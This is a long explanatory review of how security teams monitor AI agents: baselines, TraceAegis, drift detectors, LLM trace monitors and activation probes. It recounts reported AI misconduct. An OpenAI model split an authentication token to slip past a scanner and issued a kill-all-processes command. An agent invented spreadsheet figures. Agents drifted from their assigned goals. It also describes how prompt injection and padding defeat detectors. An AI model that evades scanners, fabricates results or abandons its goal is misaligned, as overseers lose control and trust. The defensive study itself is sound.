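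Vague instructions leave an agent to choose between reasonable interpretations. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues spelled out what counted as success, the share of tasks that an agent built on GPT-5 completed in all three attempts rose from 45.4 to 57.6 percent. An agent can also choose different plans for a clear task. Even when the researchers gave three smaller models a fixed plan and set the temperature to zero, all three failed some attempts at tasks they completed in others.

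In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. They suggest that more capable models may be less consistent because they have more plans to choose from. They also warn that a model update or a minor change to a prompt can alter an agent's behavior. Such a change can affect every copy of the agent at once, leaving the security team with a baseline that describes only how the agent used to behave.

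### How much repeated runs differ

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, studied short office tasks, such as finding a contact's address and sending an email. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each did 19 tasks ten times, 1,140 runs in all. The tools were simulated and always returned the same result for the same request, so any variation came from the models.

To compare two runs, Yagubyan counted how many tool names he would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other. He divided that number by the length of the longer sequence and subtracted the result from 1. Suppose one run looks up a contact and sends an email, and another searches the inbox before doing the same. The sequences differ by one insertion and the longer has three calls, so their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The average similarity in the study was 0.87. Five models scored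 between 0.87 and 0.92, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.71.

The arguments of the calls, which are the details an agent fills in, varied more. Yagubyan measured the overlap between two calls by dividing the number of details they shared by the number of distinct details across both. The overlap averaged 0.69 overall, 0.72 for clearly specified tasks and 0.52 for vague ones, such as a request to help prepare for tomorrow's meetings. The agents' final messages to the user matched word for word in fewer than 5 percent of comparisons.

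Yagubyan describes the variation in arguments as benign because it did not predict whether the agents did the task correctly. That is more reassuring about reliability than about security. Suppose two runs send an email with the same recipient and subject but different wording in the body. They share two of four distinct details, so the score is 0.5. If a planted instruction instead changes the recipient and leaves the subject and body alone, the score is again 0.5, so the measure cannot distinguish a redirected email from a reworded one.

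He also suggests comparing an agent's first two calls with a reference run, because 60 percent of the runs that differed did so first within two steps. But most of the tasks took only two or three calls, so the first two steps were most of the run. An agent can also follow the reference until it reads a planted instruction in the third step.

Mehta's main experiment used four models and 200 questions that each required facts from more than one article. Each model answered each question ten times, for 8,000 runs in all. The agents had only three tools, but averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions per question. Mehta then gave the same models 50 programming tasks, five times each, and let them run any command they liked. Here the number of steps varied widely:

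| Model | Different sequences in ten runs, questions | Average steps, programming | Standard deviation as share of average | Extra steps that pass at 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 53.3 | 17.7% | 24 |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 10.5 | 30.3% | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 81.8 | 46.8% | 98 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 27.9 | 68.9% | 49 |

The last column shows how many steps an attacker could add to a programming task of average length without triggering an alert at Anderson's threshold of 2.58 standard deviations.

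Outcomes varied as well. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report that an agent built on GPT-5 completed about 78 percent of the desktop tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36 percent in all ten. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test on business software, found that results varied most on complex tasks that involved several applications. But it also reports that the model Doubao scored 0.10 on an expense task in all three runs, so an agent can be consistently wrong.

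Many of the models in these studies are old, but newer ones also behave inconsistently. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each of 191 tasks in customer service and general research, and found that consistency had improved little over two years of releases. The agents chose similar types of action from one run to the next but varied the order, a pattern the researchers call "what but not when." The amount of computing they used also varied widely on the research tasks.

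These results support the Cloud Security Alliance's claim that the same prompt can yield different tool calls. But some agent behavior is still stable, since most models chose nearly the same tools in nearly the same order on short, clear office tasks.

### Why thresholds go up

When harmless runs vary, a low alert threshold produces many false alarms. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites an extreme case in which a detector trained on labeled agent traces flagged 66.7 percent of harmless activity. No team can investigate two-thirds of its harmless runs, so it raises the threshold until it can handle the remaining alerts.

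As the table shows, a run by Gemini 3 Pro could include 98 extra steps without exceeding even the 2.58 threshold. If the team raised the threshold to 4, the run could include 153. The limits would be wider still if the tool couldn't identify the agent's task and had to put short and long tasks in the same profile.

But an attacker may need only two extra steps, one to read a file and one to send it somewhere. Two extra steps would pass as normal variation for all four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which varies the least.

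### Steady totals from erratic runs

An agent's daily activity can be regular even when its individual runs vary widely. Suppose Gemini 3 Pro does 100 programming tasks a day, averaging 81.8 steps per task with a standard deviation of 38.3. If the tasks are independent, the standard deviation of the daily total is 38.3 multiplied by the square root of 100, or 383 steps. That is only 4.7 percent of the average daily total of 8,180 steps, compared with 46.8 percent for a single task. Even with daily totals this steady, an attacker could add 988 steps to an average day before the total crossed the threshold of 2.58 standard deviations.

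Bjarnason and colleagues observed the same effect in success rates. One of their agents attempted a set of 500 programming tasks ten times and solved between 31.6 and 37.0 percent of them each time. Given five attempts at each task, it would solve 52.9 percent of the tasks at least once but only 15.5 percent every time. The overall rate varied by at most 5.4 percentage points, even though more than a third of the tasks had mixed results.

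The two diagnoses mostly concern different features. The claim that agents look normal whatever they do fits features that an operator sets, such as permissions, the machine and the schedule. It also fits daily totals, where differences between runs average out, and the mix of tools, which is fairly steady. The claim that agents are too variable fits the order of calls, their arguments, the wording of messages and the length of a single long run. Which claim applies also depends on the work, since a programming agent has many more ways to do its job than an agent that books meetings.

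A bad goal will often show up in the arguments, such as a recipient's address or an account number, which may vary much less than the text around them. An agent that rewrites every email may still send each one to the right customer. Yagubyan combines all arguments in one score, which can't show how often an agent changes the recipient when nobody has interfered with it. A security team would need that figure to know whether a new recipient is a useful warning sign.

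### Comparing people and agents on the same work

Neither diagnosis can establish whether agents are harder to baseline than people without measurements of people too. People's behavior can be irregular. A healthcare security leader quoted by Pogorelec describes authorized users who log in several times in three months and then stay away for six months or a year.

The closest existing comparison is *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025). Forty-eight people and four agents worked on 16 tasks, such as analyzing data, writing reports and designing a logo. Three people and all four agents did each task. The researchers used a language model to group clicks, keystrokes and commands into larger steps, and measured what share of their steps any two workers had in common. On average, two people shared 83.5 percent of their steps, and two agents shared 70.2 percent.

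Wang and colleagues attribute much of the agents' apparent extra variability to agents that got stuck partway through. The steps were also so broad that "process the data" counted as the same step whether a worker used a spreadsheet or wrote a program, and agents nearly always wrote programs.

Broad steps can also hide misconduct. One agent couldn't read some scanned bills, so it invented plausible figures and put them in a spreadsheet. The researchers found that in such cases their summary of the agent's steps often just repeated the user's instructions. The agent would have appeared to be doing what its user had asked if a monitor had compared only those summaries.

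Most importantly, the study compared different workers with each other, while a behavioral baseline compares a worker with their own past. A decisive study would have the same people and agents repeat equivalent tasks over several weeks, with fresh data each time so that people couldn't remember the answers. It would log the same features for both, at the same level of detail, and measure how much each worker varied and how much workers differed from each other.

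The researchers would also need to give some people and some agents a secret harmful goal, such as sending one document to an outsider, and compare detection rates for people and agents at the same false alarm rate. If the agents were harder to catch, the researchers could remove one feature at a time to find out why. Wide variation in harmless runs would support the Cloud Security Alliance's diagnosis. If harmless and harmful runs were equally steady and looked alike, the vendors who call agents too regular would be right.

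### What security teams say

Security teams disagree about whether they can build baselines for agents. Pogorelec reported in November 2026 on a survey sponsored by Abnormal AI, which sells behavioral security software. Nearly half of the respondents said their organizations were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines of normal agent behavior. About two in five said theirs were very or extremely effective.

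Roughly half of the respondents said they kept baselines for agents, compared with 76.2 percent for user sign-ins. If the organizations without agent baselines are mostly the ones that rated themselves not at all effective, the low ratings may come more from not trying the method than from its failing. The high ratings are also hard to interpret, because a team may consider its baseline effective if it produces few alerts, and a baseline that misses every hijacked agent can also produce few alerts.

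About 72 percent of respondents said they were better prepared to detect unusual behavior from non-human identities than from people. This is not so surprising, because non-human identities also include accounts that run scheduled backups or pass data between applications, and those accounts do behave repetitively. Forty-three percent of respondents expected AI agents to receive the largest share of their organizations' spending on behavioral monitoring over the next two years, more than three times the percentage who chose any other answer.

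## The view that baselines can be rebuilt for agents

Other researchers and vendors argue that a baseline can still work for agents if it profiles their tool calls instead of login hours and typing rhythm. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (Huang, Mehmood and colleagues, 2025), a design for securing networks of agents, suggests that security teams can define an agent's behavior more precisely than a person's because the agent works toward programmed objectives within set limits. But it concedes that an agent that has adapted to its work is hard to distinguish from a compromised one.

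Security researchers made a similar move in the 1990s, when some of them stopped profiling users and began profiling programs.

### System calls as a program's signature

In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues built profiles of Unix programs such as sendmail, which delivers email. A program makes system calls to ask the operating system for services such as opening a file. Forrest and colleagues recorded the names and order of these calls, but not their timing or arguments.

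The method slides a window along the record of a normal run and notes which calls follow each call, and at what distance. Suppose a program makes eight calls: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. (The call mmap loads a file into memory, and getrlimit looks up a limit on resources.) If the window extends three calls ahead, the profile lists "read" and "getrlimit" one place after "open," "mmap" two places after it, and "mmap" and "close" three places after it. The profile has a similar entry for each of the other calls.

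If the fourth call in a new run is "open" instead of "mmap," the change creates four pairs that are not in the profile. For example, "open" now comes directly after another "open." A run of eight calls contains 18 pairs, so the mismatch rate is 4 ÷ 18, or 22 percent.

To profile sendmail, Forrest and colleagues sent 112 test messages that varied in length, content and routing. The messages produced more than 1.5 million system calls, but the profile needed only about 1,500 pairs, and almost no new ones appeared after the first 3,000 calls. The researchers then compared other activity with the profile. These are the results for a window of six calls:

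| Activity | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|
| Normal runs of other programs | 4.8% to 32.1% |
| Attack that adds text to a protected file | 4.1% |
| Attack that overflows sendmail's memory (four runs) | 1.5% to 4.2% |
| Two mail accounts that forward to each other forever | 1.8% |
| Two failed break-ins | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Attack through an old "decode" mail alias | 0.3% |

Every attack left some mismatches, which is impressive for a method that ignores what the calls do. But the score measures how strange a run is, not how harmful. The forwarding loop was an innocent mistake, yet it scored six times as high as the decode attack, so a threshold low enough to catch the attack would also flag the loop.

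Forrest and colleagues set no threshold and reported no false alarm rate, and their normal messages were artificial. *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) added normal behavior recorded from people's everyday use. Later critics complained of false alarms and described mimicry attacks, in which an intruder arranges an attack so that its system calls match the normal profile.

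The results still suggest that a program can be easier to profile than a person. The people in Schonlau's study could type any command at any moment, but sendmail is far more constrained. Forrest and colleagues expected their approach to work on many programs because a program's code rarely changes and makes its system calls at fixed places.

An agent's code is also fixed, but a language model chooses the tool calls. The precedent therefore applies best to agents that follow a set procedure, such as checking an invoice, looking up the supplier and paying, and less well to a programming agent that can run any command.

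### One profile for each job

The usual way to build a baseline for short-lived agents is to attach the profile to the agent's role, so that every copy of an invoice agent, for example, adds to the same record.

Suppose the invoice agent needs a currency converter in one run out of 200. If a tool profiles a single copy that does five runs a day for two weeks, it records 70 runs, and there is a 70 percent chance that none of them uses the converter. The first use after that would set off a false alarm. If the tool pools copies that together do 1,000 runs a day, it has a 99 percent chance of recording the converter on the first day. But it would learn an equally rare kind of cheating as normal just as fast.

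The operator can avoid some of this learning by declaring limits before the agent starts work, such as the tools it may use, the folders it may read and the addresses it may write to. A monitor can then flag anything outside these limits from the first run, and past misbehavior can't corrupt them. Forrest and colleagues knew that other researchers had written formal specifications of the operations a Unix program was allowed to perform. They preferred to learn from examples because this avoids having to work out a specification from the code. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system that takes its limits from known legitimate runs and blocks any action outside those limits.

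Within the declared limits, the monitor can raise an alert when the role uses a tool, a destination or a combination of the two for the first time. The alert's usefulness depends on how often harmless work triggers it. Payments to new bank accounts may be rare enough for someone to check each one, but an agent that answers email from the public routinely writes to new addresses.

### How TraceAegis learns a workflow

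*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), from the National University of Singapore and the Chinese payments company Ant Group, is the most fully described attempt to build such a baseline. The system needs only the inputs, outputs and order of an agent's tool calls, not the agent's prompts or reasoning. A company can record this data at the gateway between the agent and its tools.

One of the test agents works at a clinic. It looks up the keywords for a patient's symptoms, gets a list of recommended departments and fetches a checklist from each. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress, it might contact orthopedics and psychiatry in either order. In a simple record of sequences, these would be two different behaviors.

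TraceAegis avoids this by arranging the tools in levels. Each tool starts at its earliest position in any past trace. Looking up keywords always comes first and getting recommendations second. Orthopedics and psychiatry have each come third in some trace, so both go on the third level. If a new trace moves a tool to a higher level, TraceAegis updates every other trace that contains the tool and repeats this until nothing changes. Tools on the same level can run in any order.

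TraceAegis uses the levels to split a long trace into short units. The visit above becomes two units, one running from keywords through recommendations to orthopedics and one ending at psychiatry. A language model reads each unit and writes a rule with conditions and an action, such as "knee pain leads to orthopedics." It then merges rules with the same sequence of tools, so knee pain and arm pain both become acceptable reasons for an orthopedic visit.

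TraceAegis checks a new trace in two steps. It flags the trace if any unit contains a sequence absent from earlier traces. Otherwise, a language model compares the trace's details with the rules. The model accepts "chest discomfort" as a match for "chest pain," but it should reject a trace in which the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

The comparison is lenient because the model is instructed to accept two sets of conditions if at least one pair of items is similar, and to tolerate extra items. This makes sense for patients, who describe the same illness in different ways, but an attacker could exploit it by adding a malicious detail to a familiar one.

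Liu and colleagues also designed TraceAegis so that new data can add relationships between tools but never remove them. If a bad trace gets into the history, adding good data won't remove what the system learned from that trace.

### What TraceAegis caught

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on an agent that handles purchase requests for a simulated car manufacturer. They generated 1,300 harmless traces and 300 abnormal ones for each agent. In half of the abnormal traces, the agent used tools in an unfamiliar sequence, for example because a user asked the clinic agent to search for sensitive files. In the other half, the sequence was familiar but the content was wrong. The clinic agent might send a patient with back pain to psychiatry, or the purchasing agent might send a request for a supplier audit, which is a service, to the equipment division.

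The researchers tested five language models with and without TraceAegis. They didn't report false alarm rates, but their other figures imply the rates below and fit a test with 300 harmless and 300 abnormal traces. Each cell shows the result for the model alone, then with TraceAegis.

| Model | Clinic: detection rate | Clinic: false alarm rate | Purchasing: detection rate | Purchasing: false alarm rate |
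|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 76% → 93% | 52% → 36% | 35% → 71% | 1% → 22% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78% → 97% | 2% → 8% | 49% → 93% | 2% → 6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58% → 94% | 16% → 16% | 39% → 86% | 5% → 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 82% → 97% | 12% → 9% | 75% → 93% | 3% → 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78% → 96% | 5% → 3% | 76% → 93% | 4% → 7% |

TraceAegis raised the detection rate with every model. But it also raised the false alarm rate on the purchasing agent with four of the five models, so part of the improvement came from flagging more traces of every kind. Even the best result, with DeepSeek-V3 on the clinic agent, implies about 33 false alarms for every 1,000 harmless jobs.

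The levels mattered more than the rules about content. When Liu and colleagues removed the levels, the F1 score on the clinic agent fell from 0.95 to 0.50 with GPT-OSS-120B and from 0.97 to 0.76 with DeepSeek-V3. (F1 is the F-score that equally weights the detection rate and the share of alerts that are correct.) Without the levels, the system mixed gynecology, gastroenterology and oncology visits in a single rule and lost part of the oncology visit.

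The results on familiar sequences test the claim that misuse can hide inside an agent's normal routine. With DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis caught 148 of these 150 traces at the clinic and 130 of 150 in purchasing. It caught every unfamiliar sequence in purchasing, whichever model it used. So a baseline that includes content can catch much misuse that a list of tools would miss.

But these traces broke an association that recurred in the history, such as the one between back pain and orthopedics. A payment agent similarly associates each supplier with a bank account, so TraceAegis might notice a diverted payment. But it would have the same reason to flag a payment to a supplier that had really changed banks. And if an attacker asks the clinic agent for the records of a patient it has good reason to look up, the request may not break any association.

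Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on an agent that a technology company used to find security flaws in software. The agent normally collects context, prepares it, analyzes the code, checks the result by running it and writes a report. The company's red team hid instructions in a configuration file in a public code repository. In one attack, the instructions made the agent write its report before running the check. In another, they replaced a link with a script that opened an outside connection. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 manipulated traces, or 94 percent, but Liu and colleagues give no false alarm rate for this test.

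All three agents had largely fixed workflows, so they resemble sendmail more than a general-purpose assistant. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* makes the related objection that TraceAegis needs labeled templates for each scenario. A company therefore needs trustworthy past traces for every job it gives its agents.

### Detectors from 2026

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) designed *Skynet* as a single detector for many kinds of agent. It represents each run as a graph whose points are steps and whose links show that one step followed another, supplied it with data or delegated work to it. A neural network learns from graphs of harmless runs and from copies that software has deliberately broken, for example by making a step use data from an unexpected source. The training data include no real attacks.

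Skynet sorts harmless runs into several groups, because a research assistant and a payment agent can both behave normally but differently. It scores a new run by its squared distance from the nearest group. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold from the scores of harmless training runs. If 1 percent of those runs exceed it, about 1 percent of similar harmless runs will exceed it later. They report a high detection rate and a false alarm rate below 1 percent on three public benchmarks.

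That false alarm rate is much lower than TraceAegis's, but it may not hold elsewhere. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviewed the tests of eleven detectors and found that Skynet's harmless and abnormal examples came from different sources. A detector can do well on such a test by learning to recognize the source.

*Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.94 for its detector on synthetic benchmarks. The detector's main advantage is speed. It takes 32 milliseconds, while a language model acting as a judge takes 556 to 734 milliseconds to reach an F1 of up to 0.95. A detector that fast could check an agent's plan before the agent acts on it.

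### The commercial case

*Agent Behavior Analytics*, a 2026 white paper from Exabeam, recommends that companies give long-lived agents their own accounts in the staff directory, like employees. Exabeam's existing rules would then apply to them unchanged. Exabeam sells UEBA software, so it has a financial interest in the idea that baselines work on agents. The advice is still sensible, because a monitor can't build a history for an agent whose actions appear under several people's names.

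The software learns most baselines over about 14 days. It then looks for signs such as a jump in the amount of text an agent processes, an abnormal rate of requests, an unusual sequence of tools or the first use of a tool. Exabeam says each of these signs is usually weak evidence, so the software groups alerts that occur close together and opens a case when their combined risk is high enough.

In one hypothetical example, an insider reconfigures an agent that handles support tickets so that it sends customer data to an outsider. Exabeam expects its software to detect the extra database queries, the first use of sensitive fields and the bulk transfers. This is plausible because the agent is doing several things it has never done before.

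Another example is harder to detect because the attacker uses the agent to do its normal job. The attacker steals the credentials of an agent that reviews code and uses them to approve changes that contain a backdoor. Exabeam says its software can currently look for unusual use of the account, and that it is working on a way to detect approvals made without first analyzing the code. An attacker could evade that check by running the analysis first.

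Exabeam acknowledges that agents that finish within hours or days may never build up a baseline, that it can't yet link all of an agent's credentials to one identity, and that it does not try to infer intent. But its white paper gives no detection or false alarm rates. The paper also lists unusual sequences of actions as a warning sign, even though it says that two runs of the same workflow may produce completely different sequences. If harmless runs rarely repeat a sequence, an unusual one is weak evidence of a problem.

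### When the work changes

A baseline should flag an agent that uses a tool for the first time, but it will do so whether an attacker planted an instruction to use it or the operator added the tool that morning.

Abbasi and colleagues tested how new tools affect several detectors trained on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic traces in which some agents obey planted instructions. One detector, a neural network that reads the sequence of tools, flagged 4.5 percent of harmless traces when every tool had appeared in its training data. It flagged 73.7 percent when the researchers hid all the tool names, so that every tool looked new. Training the network with some of the names hidden kept its false alarm rate between 5 and 7 percent, but it still became worse at telling hijacked traces from harmless ones.

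New tasks caused much less trouble than new tools. On 35 unfamiliar tasks that used familiar tools, the detectors did about as well as before. An operator can probably ask an agent to write a new kind of report without disturbing a good profile, but connecting the agent to a new database may require a new learning period.

These detectors were trained on labeled attacks as well as harmless traces, so they weren't pure baselines. A pure baseline that flags every first use of a tool would do worse, because it would flag every run with a new tool until someone updated the baseline. Operators could reduce the problem by entering planned changes into the monitor in advance, which is another reason to declare an agent's limits.

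### Whether the test attacks resembled real ones

For the most part, they did not. TraceAegis's red-team test comes closest, since the attackers used a method based on a known vulnerability, hiding instructions in a file that a working agent would fetch. But the team ran the attacks in a sandbox and designed them to disturb the agent's workflow, which is what TraceAegis is built to detect.

The public benchmarks are more artificial. Abbasi and colleagues found that the text "2026" appeared in 74 percent of AgentDrift's harmless training traces but in only 5 percent of the attacked ones, because the software that generated them used different templates for each. In AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of real models, five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6 percent of the hijacked traces and in none of the harmless ones. Simply searching for those phrases would have outperformed most of the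 detectors, but a real attacker has no reason to use them.

Detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance on AgentDojo. They scored a hijacked trace above a harmless one between 47 and 52 percent of the time. When Abbasi and colleagues trained the same kinds of detector on AgentDojo, the figure rose to between 74 and nearly 100 percent. The two benchmarks differ in many ways, so the researchers can't say which difference caused the failure.

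Real attackers also adapt to defenses. Some of the detectors relied on the length of the text that tools returned, which an attacker can change. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each planted instruction in AgentDrift, the detection rate of the network that reads tool sequences fell from 68 percent to zero. They didn't check whether agents would still obey the longer instructions. Of the eleven evaluations they reviewed, only the one for a detector called Praetor tested attackers who adapt.

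A rebuilt baseline can raise the total variation limit, but not for an attack made up of actions the agent often takes for good reasons. In tests by Abbasi and colleagues, only one detector still worked on AgentDojo without being trained on it. That detector used no baseline and instead checked whether each action served the user's request.

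## The view that monitors should look for a change of goal

A detector that checks whether an action serves the user's request compares the agent's actions with its task instead of with its past behavior. Some security vendors want to build monitoring around a similar idea. In *Detecting Intent Drift in AI Agents With Runtime Behavioral Data*, Ben Naim (2026) argues for this approach on behalf of ARMO, which sells cloud security software, and raises the same objections to baselines as the Cloud Security Alliance.

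Ben Naim distinguishes an anomaly, an event the system hasn't seen before, from intent drift, a change in what the agent is trying to accomplish. Intent drift may be visible only across a series of actions that are each ordinary. An attacker can cause it by planting an instruction, corrupting a tool or inserting a false memory, but it can also start without an attacker, for example after a model update.

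In the article's main example, a support agent normally reads a table of support tickets and posts summaries to an internal dashboard. A planted instruction makes it read a table of customers' personal details and post them to an outside address. A tool that records only "database read" and "outbound post" finds nothing new. ARMO's software raises an alert because no copy of this agent has ever read that table or contacted that address.

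But those are first-time events, measured against a pooled profile of all the agent's copies, so ARMO still uses a baseline. Aurva, another vendor, is more open about using one. Its *Runtime Intent Drift* defines "runtime intent" as the behavior a program has consistently shown, and explains that Aurva doesn't try to infer what the program is for.

### A trace with no forbidden step

Suppose an agent handles refunds, and a customer writes to ask why a refund is late. The agent's trace looks like this:

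1. It reads the customer's message.
2. It reads the month's refund records, which cover 400 customers.
3. It copies their names and account numbers into a temporary spreadsheet.
4. It uploads the spreadsheet to the company's file-sharing service.
5. It replies that the refund will arrive on Friday, and includes a link to the file.

The agent has permission for every step. Even the sequence is familiar, because the finance manager asks the agent to send the same records to an outside auditor at the end of each month. The trace is suspicious only because the agent was asked about one late refund and had no reason to send out 400 customers' details.

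A monitor that has only the trace can't distinguish the theft from the auditor's report. Suppose 5 percent of harmless runs include an export like this, and every theft does. The total variation distance between harmless runs and thefts is then 0.95, and a detector that flags every export has a false alarm rate of 5 percent. If the monitor also has the task description, and only one harmless run in 1,000 includes an export that the task doesn't call for, the distance rises to 0.999. However, this requires some way to judge what a task calls for.

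### Goal drift over long runs

Alignment researchers use "goal drift" for a slower process, in which an agent departs from its assigned goal over a long run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested four models as managers of a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, set the agent's goal as either maximizing profits or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news articles and emails with arguments for the other goal, but no orders to adopt it.

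The drift score is the share of its budget that the agent put into stocks serving its goal without this pressure, minus the share it put into them with the pressure. If the share fell from 80 percent to 60 percent, the score is 0.2. When the goal was profit and the prompt simply stated it, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. When the goal was low emissions, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A more forceful prompt, which told the agent to ignore everything but its goal, reduced the drift considerably.

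In another experiment, the agents had to pursue profit for a while, then return to cutting emissions and sell the stocks they no longer needed. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 simulated quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, and its failure to sell the old ones was slight even after 64 quarters.

The agents generally drifted more by failing to sell than by buying. This kind of drift is hard to detect for any monitor that scores tool calls, because an agent that fails to sell makes no sale call to score.

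Arike and colleagues also found signs that the agents drifted because they imitated their own earlier behavior. When the researchers replaced the agents' earlier messages with nonsense, the models that had drifted most also tended to have the most trouble returning to the task, though most of these correlations were not statistically significant. If imitation is the cause, a behavioral baseline built from 16 quarters of buying for profit would flag the agent that correctly switched to low emissions and not the one that kept buying for profit.

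In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the stock-trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from minor fluctuations, these models showed no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. But several did drift when they took over a portfolio from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted. In the hardest version of the test, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal within ten quarters. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the stocks they had taken over.

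*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents under pressure to break a rule in their system prompt were much more likely to do so if the rule conflicted with values such as security and privacy than if it supported them.

Without such pressure, recent agents seem to stay on task for a long time. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) tested agents that spent hours building browser games, with around a thousand model calls per game. Judges rated whether each agent's work still served the task and, separately, whether it followed the agent's original plan. On large games, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's work that followed the plan fell from 100 to 91.4 percent in the last quarter of the run, but all of its work still served the task. Most of the unplanned work was on features approved after the agent wrote its plan. A monitor that treated the plan as the goal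 would have raised false alarms about that work.

### A second model that reads the trace

The most direct way to check an agent against its task is to give the task and the trace to a second language model. The second model returns a verdict, often with a severity level and an explanation.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why the company adopted this method for an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. In one case, the model was given a problem to solve but tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions from the server that graded them. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program ran, so the scanner did not detect the whole string.

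OpenAI suspended access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole trace as it grows. The monitor can pause the session and ask the user whether to continue. To test it and the other new safeguards, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

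OpenAI gives no detection rate or false alarm rate for this test. It says the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions, which suggests that false alarms were a problem. The severity ratings also seem lenient. In one missed case, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on the machine, and the command did no harm only because it timed out.

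A much larger trial covers the coding agents that OpenAI's staff use. The monitor, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything an agent saw and did, including its reasoning. According to IT Brief Australia, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of traces in five months. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many caused by OpenAI's red team, and none at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming.

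That is fewer than one moderate alert per 10,000 traces, few enough for human reviewers to handle. But an alert rate doesn't measure how much the monitor missed. OpenAI's best evidence on missed cases is that the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported independently, along with others they hadn't. Employees report only what they notice, so they and the monitor could both have missed a well-hidden case. A monitor from the same company as the agent may also share some of its flaws. And the monitor reviewed traces after the fact, so it could detect a theft only after it had happened.

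The choice of model also matters, because the five models Liu and colleagues tested without TraceAegis differed widely in both detection and false alarm rates.

### Changes inside the model

While a language model reads, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations, which represent the text so far. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to use activations to detect what they call task drift, in which a model departs from the user's instructions because of text it has retrieved.

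The method records the model's activations after it reads only the user's request, and again after it also reads a retrieved document. It subtracts the first activations from the second, and a simple classifier uses the difference to estimate the probability that the document contained an instruction.

Suppose a model had only two activations, with values of (2, 1) after the request. A harmless document changes them to (3, 1), a difference of (1, 0). A document with a hidden instruction changes them to (3, 5), a difference of (1, 4). The classifier could learn from many such examples that a large change in the second number suggests a hidden instruction. Real models have thousands of activations in each layer, but the calculation is the same.

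Abdelnabi and colleagues trained the classifier on documents with harmless instructions inserted, such as trivia questions, and tested it on documents with malicious instructions. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, was at least 0.99 on all six models they tested, where guessing would give 0.5. On a harder set of about 13,000 examples, with longer documents, more languages and subtler instructions, the AUC was 0.934, and it rose to 0.989 after retraining.

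These experiments mainly involved a model answering one request about one document, whereas an agent may read dozens of tool results in a run. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, tested a simpler version of the method on agents, using a classifier that reads the activations once, just before the model responds, and subtracts nothing. Its AUC was between 0.934 and 0.979 across eight models, including the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, when tested on simulated workplaces, attacks and system prompts that weren't in its training data.

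A company can't read the activations of a closed model that it rents from a vendor. Detectors such as *DriftNet* (2026) avoid the problem by using only the logged trace. Dong and colleagues instead suggest running the closed model's traces through a small open model and classifying the small model's activations. In their tests on open models, this worked about as well as using the activations of the model that produced the trace.

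### What the activation classifiers learned

High AUC scores like these can be misleading. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, built a classifier from seven numbers that describe only position in the conversation and text length. It reached an AUC between 0.91 and 0.98 without using the model's activations or the meaning of the words.

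It did so well because the usual test compares the moment just after an agent reads an attack with other moments in the same run, and attacks tend to arrive at predictable points and make the text longer. Kale and Vishwanath therefore added harder comparisons, such as the same moment in a run without the attack. They also retrained the classifier with harmless examples that matched the attacks in position and formatting. The table shows how often each version flagged what the agent had just read, using the median of six models at the default threshold.

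| What the agent has just read | Familiar applications: usual → matched training | New applications: usual → matched training |
|---|---|---|
| An attack in plain text | 98% → 96% | 95% → 58% |
| The same tool result without the attack | 80% → 17% | 70% → 6% |
| A harmless notice formatted like an attack | 98% → 11% | 94% → 10% |
| A harmless instruction to a human reader | 90% → 33% | 82% → 15% |

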